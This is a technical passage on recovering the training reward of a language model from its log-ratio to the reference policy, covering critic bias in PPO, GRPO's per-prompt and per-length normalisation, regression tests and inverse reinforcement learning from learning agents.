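The first bracket depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when an investigator compares two responses to the same prompt. The last term is the bias, which can make one response look better than another with the same reward because different responses pass through different states.

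At λ = 1, the bias is zero for any critic. At λ = 0, e(s) is the average residual of the next token, known as the critic's *Bellman residual*, and the bias is minus the sum of these Bellman residuals along the response.

In the two-token example, e is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 after A and 0 after B, so both A responses gain an extra 0.3(1 − λ). The best response should outgrow a B response by 0.4 per unit of total step, but it does so by 0.7 at λ = 0 and by 0.415 at λ = 0.95. The gap between the two A responses is 1 at every λ, because they pass through the same states. Comparing responses that differ only in their last token therefore removes the critic's bias, just as it earlier removed the error from large steps.

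These growth rates hold for a fixed policy and a fixed critic. Both change during training, so the final reading contains the average of e over the run. Early errors remain in the log-ratio even if the critic later becomes accurate.

### How errors accumulate with length

The factor 1 − λ is only 0.05 when λ = 0.95, but it multiplies a sum over every later position in the response. The size of the product depends on whether e(s) keeps the same sign across those positions.

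The term e(s) equals a weighted average of the critic's errors at later positions, minus its error at the current one. With λ = 0.95, the weights are centred about 20 tokens ahead. So e(s) is large where the policy usually moves from a state where the critic's error is large to one where it is small.

Suppose the first token decides whether the answer uses a numbered-list layout. The layout has no effect on the reward. The critic overestimates the value by 0.2 as long as the text keeps to the layout, and is accurate otherwise. At each later token there is a 1% chance that the policy abandons the layout for good. Take two responses of the same length and with the same reward, one that keeps the layout to the end and one that never uses it. The table gives the reward gap an investigator would read in favour of the layout, if the policy and critic have not changed much yet:

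| Length in tokens | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 800 | 1.80 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0 |

At 400 tokens and λ = 0.95, the error e averages only about −0.04 per position. Over 399 positions, this adds up to a false reward gap of 0.81, which is most of the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The bias is almost as large as at λ = 0 because the layout is much longer than the lookahead of about 20 tokens at λ = 0.95.

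Such a response is rare, since about 2% of the responses that start in the layout keep it for 400 tokens. The accumulated error, averaged over the policy's own samples, equals a constant for the prompt because the probabilities must sum to one. The bias therefore matters mainly for unusual responses.

Errors that vary randomly from one position to the next cause less bias. If e had a typical size of 0.2 and an independent random sign at each of 400 positions, the bias would typically be about 0.05 × 0.2 × √400 = 0.2.

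If e is positive at most positions, extra tokens lower the log-ratio, so training appears to penalise length. This can happen when developers initialise the critic from a reward model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, which makes most residuals positive. Suppose they rise by 0.001 per token and the response could end at any point. With λ = 0.95, e is then about 0.02, and each extra token lowers the log-ratio by about 0.001 per unit of total step. The reward of an answer 300 tokens longer than another would seem about 0.3 lower.

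Yuan, Yue and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When PPO training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its maths performance fell, although the reward checked only the final answer. Training the critic beforehand on responses from the frozen policy prevented this. An investigator who compared a long and a short answer from the failed run could have wrongly concluded that the reward favoured shorter answers.

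### Which λ developers use

Yuan, Yue and colleagues describe λ = 0.95 as the usual default for generalized advantage estimation in training from human feedback, inherited from video games and simulated robots. With this value, the final reward has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, in the advantage estimate for a token 100 places from the end. The learning signal for early tokens in a long response therefore comes almost entirely from the critic.

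They recommend λ = 1 for training the critic and a value from 0.95 to just under 1 for the policy. In their tests on AIME problems, accuracy was 41.3% with a policy λ of 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. When λ is below 1, errors in the critic bias the policy gradient, as the original analysis of GAE shows, because the advantage estimate includes the critic's predictions for later states, which depend on the chosen token. Their argument that using a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias holds only for the prediction that GAE subtracts for the current state.

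Other developers use λ = 1. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2025) searched values from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best on maths responses of at most 1,024 tokens. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) also sets λ to 1 in its PPO comparison. An investigator should therefore find out which λ the policy's updates used, since the critic's λ can differ.

PPO implementations often also rescale the advantages. Kazemnejad and colleagues shift and divide them so that each batch has mean 0 and variance 1. The shift is the same for every token, so it cancels. The division changes the scale from batch to batch but affects all the prompts in a batch equally.

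### How wrong critics are

Researchers estimate the true value of a partial response by having the policy finish it many times and averaging the rewards. This *Monte Carlo* estimate is easy to make but takes a lot of compute.

Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024) compared the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values estimated from 256 continuations of each reasoning step. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value. For their largest model, DeepSeekMath 7B trained on competition maths problems, the critic's accuracy started low and rose gradually to 65%. The critic often rated hopeless solutions as promising and promising ones as hopeless, and its errors grew toward the end of the solution. They also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest value. For most of the training, it did little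 better than the 20% expected by chance.

The usual quality check did not reveal the problem. The critics' *explained variance*, the share of the variation in rewards that their predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. One likely reason is that a critic can score well on this measure by predicting which problems are easy, even if it can't predict which steps help. The reading depends on differences between steps, because differences between problems are constant for each prompt and cancel in the log-ratio.

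More recent critics show similar problems. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied PPO on Qwen3-8B-Base at five checkpoints in training. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 maths problems. They marked nine positions along every response, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each position to estimate its Monte Carlo value. Between neighbouring positions, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, which is no better than chance. In one response, the model wrongly declared that an equation had only one solution, and the critic's prediction rose by 0.04 although the Monte Carlo value fell by 0.99.

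This test counts small changes in value as heavily as large ones, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They froze a policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten random seeds for each critic size. Larger critics were not noticeably more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. In one comparison on problems like those in training, the mean squared error was 0.067, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error of 0.2 in the layout example is therefore realistic in size. None of these measurements tests whether real errors persist along a response in the same way.

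Shan and colleagues also tested how well the critic ranks candidate continuations. It picked the best of two 60% of the time (chance is 50%), the best of four 39% of the time (chance is 25%) and the best of eight 20% of the time (chance is 12.5%).

Two groups have trained better critics. Shan and colleagues' critic reasons in text before it gives a score, which raised the accuracy with eight candidates to 33%. Wang, Li and colleagues' critic adds up a contribution from each token to get the log-odds of success. With the policy held fixed, it predicted the direction of change 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. When they trained it alongside the policy, its advantages at λ = 1 had the same sign as the Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did at the last four checkpoints.

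A developer can also replace the trained critic with Monte Carlo estimates during training, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do with nine continuations per step. These estimates are noisy, but their errors average to zero in every state, so e(s) is zero and they add no bias to the reading. Each training step took up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one, but both models reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time.

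Most of these experiments used λ = 1 for the policy, where even a very poor critic adds noise to the tabular update without changing its average. The same critics would be a serious problem for an investigator reading the reward from a policy trained with λ = 0.95.

### GRPO gives each prompt its own scale

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token of a response the same advantage:

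Â = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

When a useful step and a mistake in the same response get equal credit, the log-ratio of the whole response is still unbiased, as it is at λ = 1, because a token's average advantage still depends on how the responses that contain it turn out. However, equal credit makes the log-ratio noisier.

The group mean does no harm either. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the mean includes each response's own reward, which biases the gradient. Before the division, including it only multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. With groups of 16, the factor is 15/16 for every prompt.

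The division by the standard deviation is what prevents comparisons between prompts. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the advantages depend entirely on how many answers in the group are correct, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, show. In a group of 16:

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
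| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 4.13 |

A lone correct answer gets almost four times the advantage of a correct answer in a balanced group. The log-ratio gap depends on the last column, which differs by about a factor of two between these groups. An investigator would conclude that correct answers were rewarded twice as much on very hard and very easy prompts as on prompts the model solves half the time, although the reward was identical.

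The estimated advantage preserves the order of the rewards within a prompt. If the other rewards in a group stay the same, raising one response's reward never lowers its advantage. The ratios between reward gaps are less reliably preserved. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.87. If 15 responses earn 0 and one earns either 1 or 10, its advantage is 3.87 in both cases, so the advantage can understate how good a rare, exceptional response is.

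A KL penalty doesn't restore a common reward scale across prompts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the policy that GRPO would reach if it solved each round exactly, without clipping and with a penalty of strength β toward a fixed reference. This policy is an exponential tilt of the reference in which the log-ratios of right and wrong answers differ by 1/(βσ), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the previous policy. The true reward gap is 1, but multiplying the log-ratio difference by β gives 2 if the previous policy was right half the time and about 10 if it was right 99% of the time. An investigator who knows that policy's success rate on the prompt can calculate σ and correct the gap. Without a penalty, they would need the success rate at every step.

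These figures assume exact natural-gradient steps. Ordinary gradients already give more weight to prompts of medium difficulty, so dividing by the spread partly corrects that imbalance. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO weights a prompt with success rate p by √(p(1 − p)), while REINFORCE weights it by p(1 − p). With very large groups, GRPO would reduce the earlier 250-fold difference between prompts with success rates of 50% and 0.1% to about 16-fold. With groups of 16, the difference is still about 125-fold, because 98% of the groups on the harder prompt contain no correct answer and so produce no update.

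Wang, Basu and colleagues are concerned that GRPO rewards lucky guesses too strongly, and propose giving every correct answer the same advantage. This doesn't make prompts comparable either, because their method scales the advantage of wrong answers so that the group's advantages still sum to zero. In a group of 16, the gap between correct and wrong answers' advantages ranges from 1.07 times the fixed advantage with one correct answer to 16 times with fifteen.

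RLOO doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so it keeps the same scale for every prompt on average. This need not lower performance much. In a comparison by Shan and colleagues on six maths benchmarks, RLOO averaged 49.9% and GRPO 50.2%.

### Dividing by response length

The standard GRPO objective also averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, as *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* explains. Each token in an 800-token response therefore gets a quarter of the weight of a token in a 200-token response with the same advantage.

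It is tempting to think that the larger number of tokens makes up for the smaller push on each. In the tabular calculation it doesn't. If every token of a response gets the same number, the pushes telescope as they do at λ = 1, and the response's log-ratio grows by that number once, minus a constant for the prompt. Here the number is the advantage divided by the length. In a balanced group, where right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, the result is:

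| Answer | Length | Advantage ÷ length | Reward read from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 0.00500 | 1.00 |
| Right | 800 | 0.00125 | 0.63 |
| Wrong | 800 | −0.00125 | 0.38 |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.00500 | 0.00 |

The last column uses a scale set from the two short answers. From it, an investigator would wrongly infer both that correct answers earned more reward when they were short and that wrong answers earned more when they were long.

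Right answers still rank above wrong ones, but with graded rewards the order can change. A response with an advantage of 1.5 and 600 tokens gets 1.5/600 = 0.0025, while one with an advantage of 0.5 and 100 tokens gets 0.5/100 = 0.005, so the weaker response would appear to have the higher reward.

Dividing by length also stops the group mean from cancelling, because the subtracted mean then takes more from a short response than from a long one. Length depends on tokens the policy has yet to write, so this error depends on more than the current state. The apparent preference therefore shifts as the model improves. When 15 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.26, so length makes little difference among them. The wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87, so the reward read from the policy is much higher for a long wrong answer than for a short one.

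An investigator can avoid distorting the ranking by comparing responses of equal length to the same prompt. The size of the log-ratio gap still depends on the length they choose, since the same reward gap produces a log-ratio gap four times as large at 200 tokens as at 800. Some later versions of GRPO replace or remove its normalisation, so the investigator needs to know which version the developers ran before applying any correction.

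## How can the reading be tested on a trained model?

An investigator who knows the reward used to train a model can test the reading by regressing log-ratios on rewards. After exact training, the points for each prompt lie on a straight line, and every prompt has the same slope, the total step c. Each kind of departure from exact training produces a different pattern around the line, so the test can also suggest which departure occurred. No one appears to have published this regression for a language model trained with PPO or GRPO. Researchers have recovered rewards by observing agents as they learn, but in much smaller problems.

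### The regression

Take one prompt and several responses to it. Find each response's reward r and log-ratio ℓ, then subtract the prompt's averages to get r̃ and ℓ̃. The subtraction removes the unknown constant for the prompt. The least-squares line has slope

b = Σ ℓ̃ r̃ / Σ r̃²

and the share of the variation in log-ratios that the reward accounts for is

R² = (Σ ℓ̃ r̃)² / (Σ ℓ̃² × Σ r̃²)

Under an exact tilt, ℓ̃ = c r̃, so the fitted slope is b = c and R² = 1. The investigator can fit one slope to all prompts together, then a separate slope for each prompt.

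The reward used in the test has to include everything that training rewarded. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave a reward of 1 only if both the answer and its format were correct. In a regression on the answer alone, a correct but badly formatted answer would appear to contradict the reading. Numerical errors also matter for long responses, because independent errors of about 0.01 in each token's log-ratio add up to about 0.3 over 1,000 tokens.

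When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, a simpler test, which doesn't require c, is whether all the right answers to a prompt have the same log-ratio. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so the right answers keep their relative probabilities.

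A model could pass this test without being an exponential tilt. The update in their theorem swaps the two policies in the KL penalty of mirror descent. It multiplies each probability by β/(λ − r), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With λ = 2 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the gaps between successive log-ratios are 0.29 and 0.41, whereas an exponential tilt would make them equal. The investigator needs at least three reward levels to tell these updates apart.

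### Which responses to score

An exact tilt gives the same line for any set of responses, but other policies don't. The earlier example with three responses, where one small step of REINFORCE lowers the probability of the best but rarest response, shows how much the choice can matter:

| Policy | Weight on each response | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step, c = 2 | Equal | 2 | 1 |
| Exact step, c = 2 | Reference probability | 2 | 1 |
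| One small REINFORCE step | Equal | 0.28α | 0.68 |
| One small REINFORCE step | Reference probability | 0.40α | 0.98 |

In a large random sample from the reference, responses appear roughly in proportion to their reference probabilities. The regression on such a sample would have an R² of 0.98, even though the log-ratios rank the best response below the second-best. A high R² on sampled responses is therefore good evidence only about common responses.

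Sampling from the trained policy causes a different problem, because it selects responses partly by their log-ratios. Suppose each log-ratio is 2r plus a normally distributed error which, over the reference's responses, has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. The trained policy samples responses with positive errors more often than the reference does, which raises the average error by the error's variance, or 0.25 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. The investigator would then measure a gap of 1.25 between the average log-ratios of right and wrong answers, instead of 2.

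The same selection can create a false effect of length. When the trained policy generates a response, the average log-ratio of the next token is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, which is never negative. If random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 affect every token's log-ratio, they raise the total by about 1.25 over 1,000 tokens. In responses generated by the reference, they lower it by about the same amount. A length trend that reverses between the two samples may therefore come from which model generated the responses.

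Sampling only from the reference can fail on hard prompts. If the reference answers a prompt correctly 0.1% of the time, 32 samples have a 97% chance of containing no right answer, and without one there is no reward difference to regress on. Samples from the trained policy may include right answers.

A sensible design would draw equal numbers of responses from each policy, add some that both rarely produce, and fit a separate line to each group. It would also separate prompts used in training from new ones. Training doesn't change a tabular policy on new prompts, so any slope on those prompts comes from shared parameters.

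### Patterns around the line

The residual of a response is its log-ratio minus the value on the fitted line. Each departure covered in earlier sections predicts a different pattern:

| Departure | Expected pattern | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Reward has little effect on the log-ratios of rare responses | Fit rare and common responses separately |
| Clipping | The line flattens at high and low rewards | Plot average log-ratio against a graded reward |
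| Critic error with λ below 1 | Log-ratio changes with length, in the same direction for right and wrong answers | Compare lengths among equally rewarded responses |
| Division by length | Longer right answers have lower log-ratios, and longer wrong answers higher ones | Make the same comparison for right and wrong answers separately |
| Group normalisation | Slope differs between prompts | Plot each prompt's slope against its success rate |
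| Shared parameters | Similar responses with different rewards have similar log-ratios | Compare closely matched pairs |
| Falling entropy | Likely responses have higher log-ratios at the same reward | Plot log-ratio against reference probability among right answers |

Several of these patterns can be hard to tell apart because long responses usually have low reference probabilities, and wrong answers to maths problems tend to be longer than right ones. A regression on all the responses could therefore fail to separate the effects of length, probability and reward. Looking only at right answers to the same prompt holds the reward fixed, so any remaining trend is a departure from the exact tilt. The investigator can then match responses on length to isolate the effect of reference probability, or match them on reference probability to isolate the effect of length.

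Slopes can also differ between prompts for more than one reason. Ordinary gradients make them steepest for prompts with a success rate near one half, group normalisation with exact steps makes them shallowest there, and GRPO with ordinary gradients combines the two effects.

Some of the variation in slope between prompts is noise. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a prompt's slope is about 0.35 when 16 of 32 answers are right and about 0.73 when two are. The investigator should check whether the slopes vary by more than these standard errors predict before attributing the variation to the algorithm.

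To test for effects of shared parameters, the investigator could change the final number in a correct solution to make it wrong. Under exact training, the log-ratios of the two versions would differ by c. But the policy may almost never write the edited version, and ordinary gradients could then also leave its log-ratio unrelated to its reward. Pairs that the policy samples often during training therefore give a cleaner test.

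### What several checkpoints add

With exact training, a constant step size and no KL penalty, the slope after 400 steps should be four times the slope after 100. With a KL penalty of strength β, the slope should level off toward 1/β.

Checkpoints also help separate random errors from systematic ones. Suppose the slope is 1 after 100 steps and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Steps | Slope | Residuals if errors are independent | Residuals if errors repeat |
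|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the reward falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Errors that repeat at every step grow as fast as the slope, so the error in the reward stays at 0.50. The investigator can also run the regression separately on each stage, using the log-ratio between successive checkpoints. If the residuals from different stages are correlated, the errors are at least partly systematic.

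Even random errors accumulate. Huang, Yan and colleagues study training in which every response earns a reward of 1, so none is preferred. Each step leaves the expected probabilities unchanged to first order, but sampling noise lowers the expected entropy, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each update. The same happens if every response earns −1. In ordinary training, this kind of noise would gradually separate the log-ratios of equally good answers. To limit this drift, Huang, Yan and colleagues propose a KL penalty on changes in the mix of right answers.

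Steady growth in the slope is weaker evidence than a good fit, because a smoothed reward can grow just as steadily. The final policy understates distinctions that the model learned late, so regressions on separate stages of training are more informative about them.

### Recovering a reward by watching a learner

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent is already an expert. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) instead infers the reward from an agent that is still improving.

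They assume that the agent maximises reward plus α times the entropy of its policy. Its next policy is

π_2(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_1(s,a)/α)

where Q_1 is the expected future total, including entropy bonuses, under its current policy π_1. Taking logarithms shows that α log π_2 equals Q_1 minus a number that depends only on the state. Changing Q-values by such a number has the same effect as *shaping*, a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy the same. So α log π_2 is the Q-function for a shaped version of the true reward.

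Subtracting the expected value of the next state from this Q-function gives the shaped reward itself:

α log π_2(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π_1(·|s′) ‖ π_2(·|s′))]

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. Two successive policies are therefore enough if the observer also knows α, γ and how actions change the state. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the observer can remove the shaping and recover the reward up to a constant.

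This formula uses the new policy's log-probability rather than its log-ratio to the old one, because the assumed update doesn't multiply the old policy by anything. It would give the wrong answer for mirror descent. In the three-response example after a total step of 2, log π is −4.13 for A, −0.08 for B and −2.76 for C. The formula would rank A last, although A has the highest reward, because it would count the reference's log-probabilities as part of the reward. The same error would occur if the formula were applied to a language model.

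Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid world, using exact policies. The learner scored −19.7 before its update and 0.72 after it. A new agent trained on the recovered reward reached the maximum of 5.68. They then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled actions from each policy and the wrong value of α, 0.7 instead of 0.3:

| Learner's method | Learner's best score | Score of agent trained on recovered reward |
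|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The method also worked on three of four simulated robots that learned with PPO. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, agents trained on the recovered rewards scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper's frequent falls early in training made falling look rewarding.

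These scores measure whether the recovered reward is useful for training, which is a weaker test than a regression on the true reward. In the robot experiments, the new agents also started by imitating the learner's last observed policy, and the reward model started from an imitation of its behaviour. A reward could be wrong about many actions and still help such an agent improve.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, make an assumption closer to REINFORCE. They suppose that the learner follows the ordinary gradient and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω. If G_t contains the gradient of each feature's expected total, one update is

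θ_{t+1} − θ_t = α_t G_t ω

The observer chooses ω to minimise the squared difference between the two sides, summed over the observed updates. This regression has an explicit solution when the features are distinguishable.

Regressing parameter changes instead of log-ratios accounts for the weighting by probability. In the three-response example, with C's reward set to 0 to fix the constant, the regression recovers the true rewards, 1 for A and 0.9 for B. But A's update is tiny, so an error of 0.001α in it would shift A's inferred reward by about 0.1.

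If the observer sees only behaviour, Ramponi and colleagues' algorithm, LOGEL, first estimates the policy parameters by imitation, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the reward weights. Its error bound falls as the observer collects more behaviour from each policy. Observing more updates cannot remove all of the bound, because errors in the estimated gradients bias the regression. In a grid-world experiment, this bias had little visible effect.

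In that grid world, LOGEL recovered the reward weights from four kinds of learner (two kinds of soft iteration, Q-learning and policy gradient). Jacq and colleagues' older method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others. LOGEL also recovered a useful reward on the Hopper robot, where their method failed. The Hopper comparison isn't entirely fair, because LOGEL received a short list of suitable features, such as the distance Hopper moved, while their method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

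An investigator with a language model's weights could try the same regression. It would need one gradient for each reward feature at each update, which is feasible for a few features. Training with Adam would complicate the regression, because Adam's parameter changes are not proportional to the gradient. The method also assumes that the observer sees each update, but saved checkpoints are often many updates apart.

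In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) remove the need for hand-chosen reward features. They observe only states and actions, so they group neighbouring episodes and fit one policy to each group. Larger groups give each fit more data but mix policies from different stages of training. They then train a neural network to learn a reward that explains the changes between the fitted policies. The method assumes REINFORCE updates with a small, known learning rate, and the experiments cover only simple motion-planning problems.

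*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) estimates expected reward as a function of a learner's parameters, using only the parameters that several gradient learners pass through. For a language model, this would show which weights give a high expected reward, but not which responses were rewarded.

An observer who sees an agent always pick the best of several options can't tell how bad the others are. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) shows that the observer can estimate those options' rewards from the choices the agent makes while still exploring. Unpenalised training has a similar problem, because the optimum loses information that an early policy still contains.

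Weaker assumptions about the learner usually give less precise rewards. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) assumes only that advertisers in repeated auctions have low regret, meaning that no fixed strategy would have done much better. It therefore recovers a set of values consistent with each advertiser's bids instead of a single value. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) shows that an observer who controls extra payments still can't learn any part of a player's payoff that doesn't depend on the player's own action. That part is the game-theory counterpart of the unknown constant for each prompt. *DIML* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the observer infers the rules that turn several learners' joint actions into payoffs.

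### What has been measured on language models

The closest published measurement to the proposed regression covers a single prompt. Yang and colleagues took 32 solutions to a problem from the AIME 2024 maths competition, all written by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Base trained by reinforcement learning. They plotted each solution's log-ratio to the base model as it accumulated token by token, and marked the solution as right or wrong. The log-ratio rose with length in every case, and longer solutions tended to end with higher log-ratios.

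An exact tilt can't produce unlimited growth of this kind, because when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the accumulated log-ratio stays within a band of width c however long the response is. But all 32 solutions came from the trained model, so sampling alone would push their log-ratios upward if the token log-ratios contained errors. Scoring solutions from the base model would show whether the trend reverses. Yang and colleagues did not report a slope, and one problem isn't enough to tell whether slopes agree between prompts.

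Researchers can also measure how far a policy is from a tilted target. Write σ for the tilt with scale c. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) explains how to estimate the KL divergence in both directions:

KL(π‖σ) = E_π[ℓ − c r] + log Z

KL(σ‖π) = E_σ[c r − ℓ] − log Z

Estimating log Z is usually the difficult part. The paper bounds it from below and above by extending many partial responses at once and copying the promising ones. The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from σ. Both tasks are easier when rewards are 0 or 1. If the reference succeeds with probability p, then Z = 1 − p + p·exp(c), and the investigator can sample from σ by mixing correct and incorrect reference answers in the right proportions.

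The two directions of the KL divergence detect different errors. Suppose σ gives a response a probability of 1% and the trained policy π gives it one in a million, with the other responses in the correct proportions to one another. Then KL(π‖σ) is only about 0.01, while KL(σ‖π) is about 0.08. The paper recommends KL(σ‖π) for finding responses that PPO has dropped, since PPO with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖σ).

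When the regression residuals are small, KL(π‖σ) is about half their variance over responses from the trained policy, so a standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.045. The slope fitted to those responses is then close to the c of the nearest tilt. An investigator can compare two policies with the same target without knowing log Z. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends comparing their expected reward minus the KL penalty, because this quantity falls in proportion to KL(π‖σ).

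*GFlowRL* (2026) compares GRPO with a known target that has three separate peaks, using artificial data instead of text. After 100 steps, GRPO matched the target better than three methods designed to fit distributions, none of which was close to converging. By 500 steps, GRPO had begun to concentrate on one peak. This is consistent with an early policy being closer to a modest tilt than a later policy is. However, if one peak was higher than the others, exact training without a penalty would also eventually concentrate there, so this result doesn't by itself show that GRPO left the exact path.

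Models trained to match a tilt would help check the regression. *DISA* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO never use the tilted distribution as an explicit target, while methods such as FlowRL do. Methods that target the tilt can rescale the reward separately for each prompt, so a successful run should give a straight line for each prompt, with different slopes. If the regression failed on such a model, the cause could be measurement error or incomplete training.

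LaSeR, the method Yang and colleagues introduced alongside their plot, fits a log-ratio directly to the reward, but only for one extra token. It uses the probability, right after each solution, of a special token that the model normally never writes. Training adds a squared-error loss that pushes 0.1 times this token's log-ratio toward 1 after a correct solution and toward 0 after a wrong one. The reference gives the token a probability of about e⁻²³, so even a reward of 1 raises it only to about e⁻¹³. Because the token remains so unlikely, log Z is almost zero, so the scores have no unknown constant and can be compared across prompts.

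With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, these scores separated the model's right and wrong solutions with an average F1 of 79.6 out of 100 on five maths benchmarks. A model trained with GRPO alone scored 49.2 when asked to check its own work. When Yang and colleagues also mixed the scores into the advantages with a weight of 0.1, average accuracy on the problems was 42.7%, compared with 41.1% without them. On general reasoning questions the scores were less accurate, and using them in the advantages made performance worse. LaSeR shows that a loss designed for the purpose can store a reward in a log-ratio. Because its scores come from that loss, they don't test whether GRPO stores the reward in the log-ratios of whole responses.
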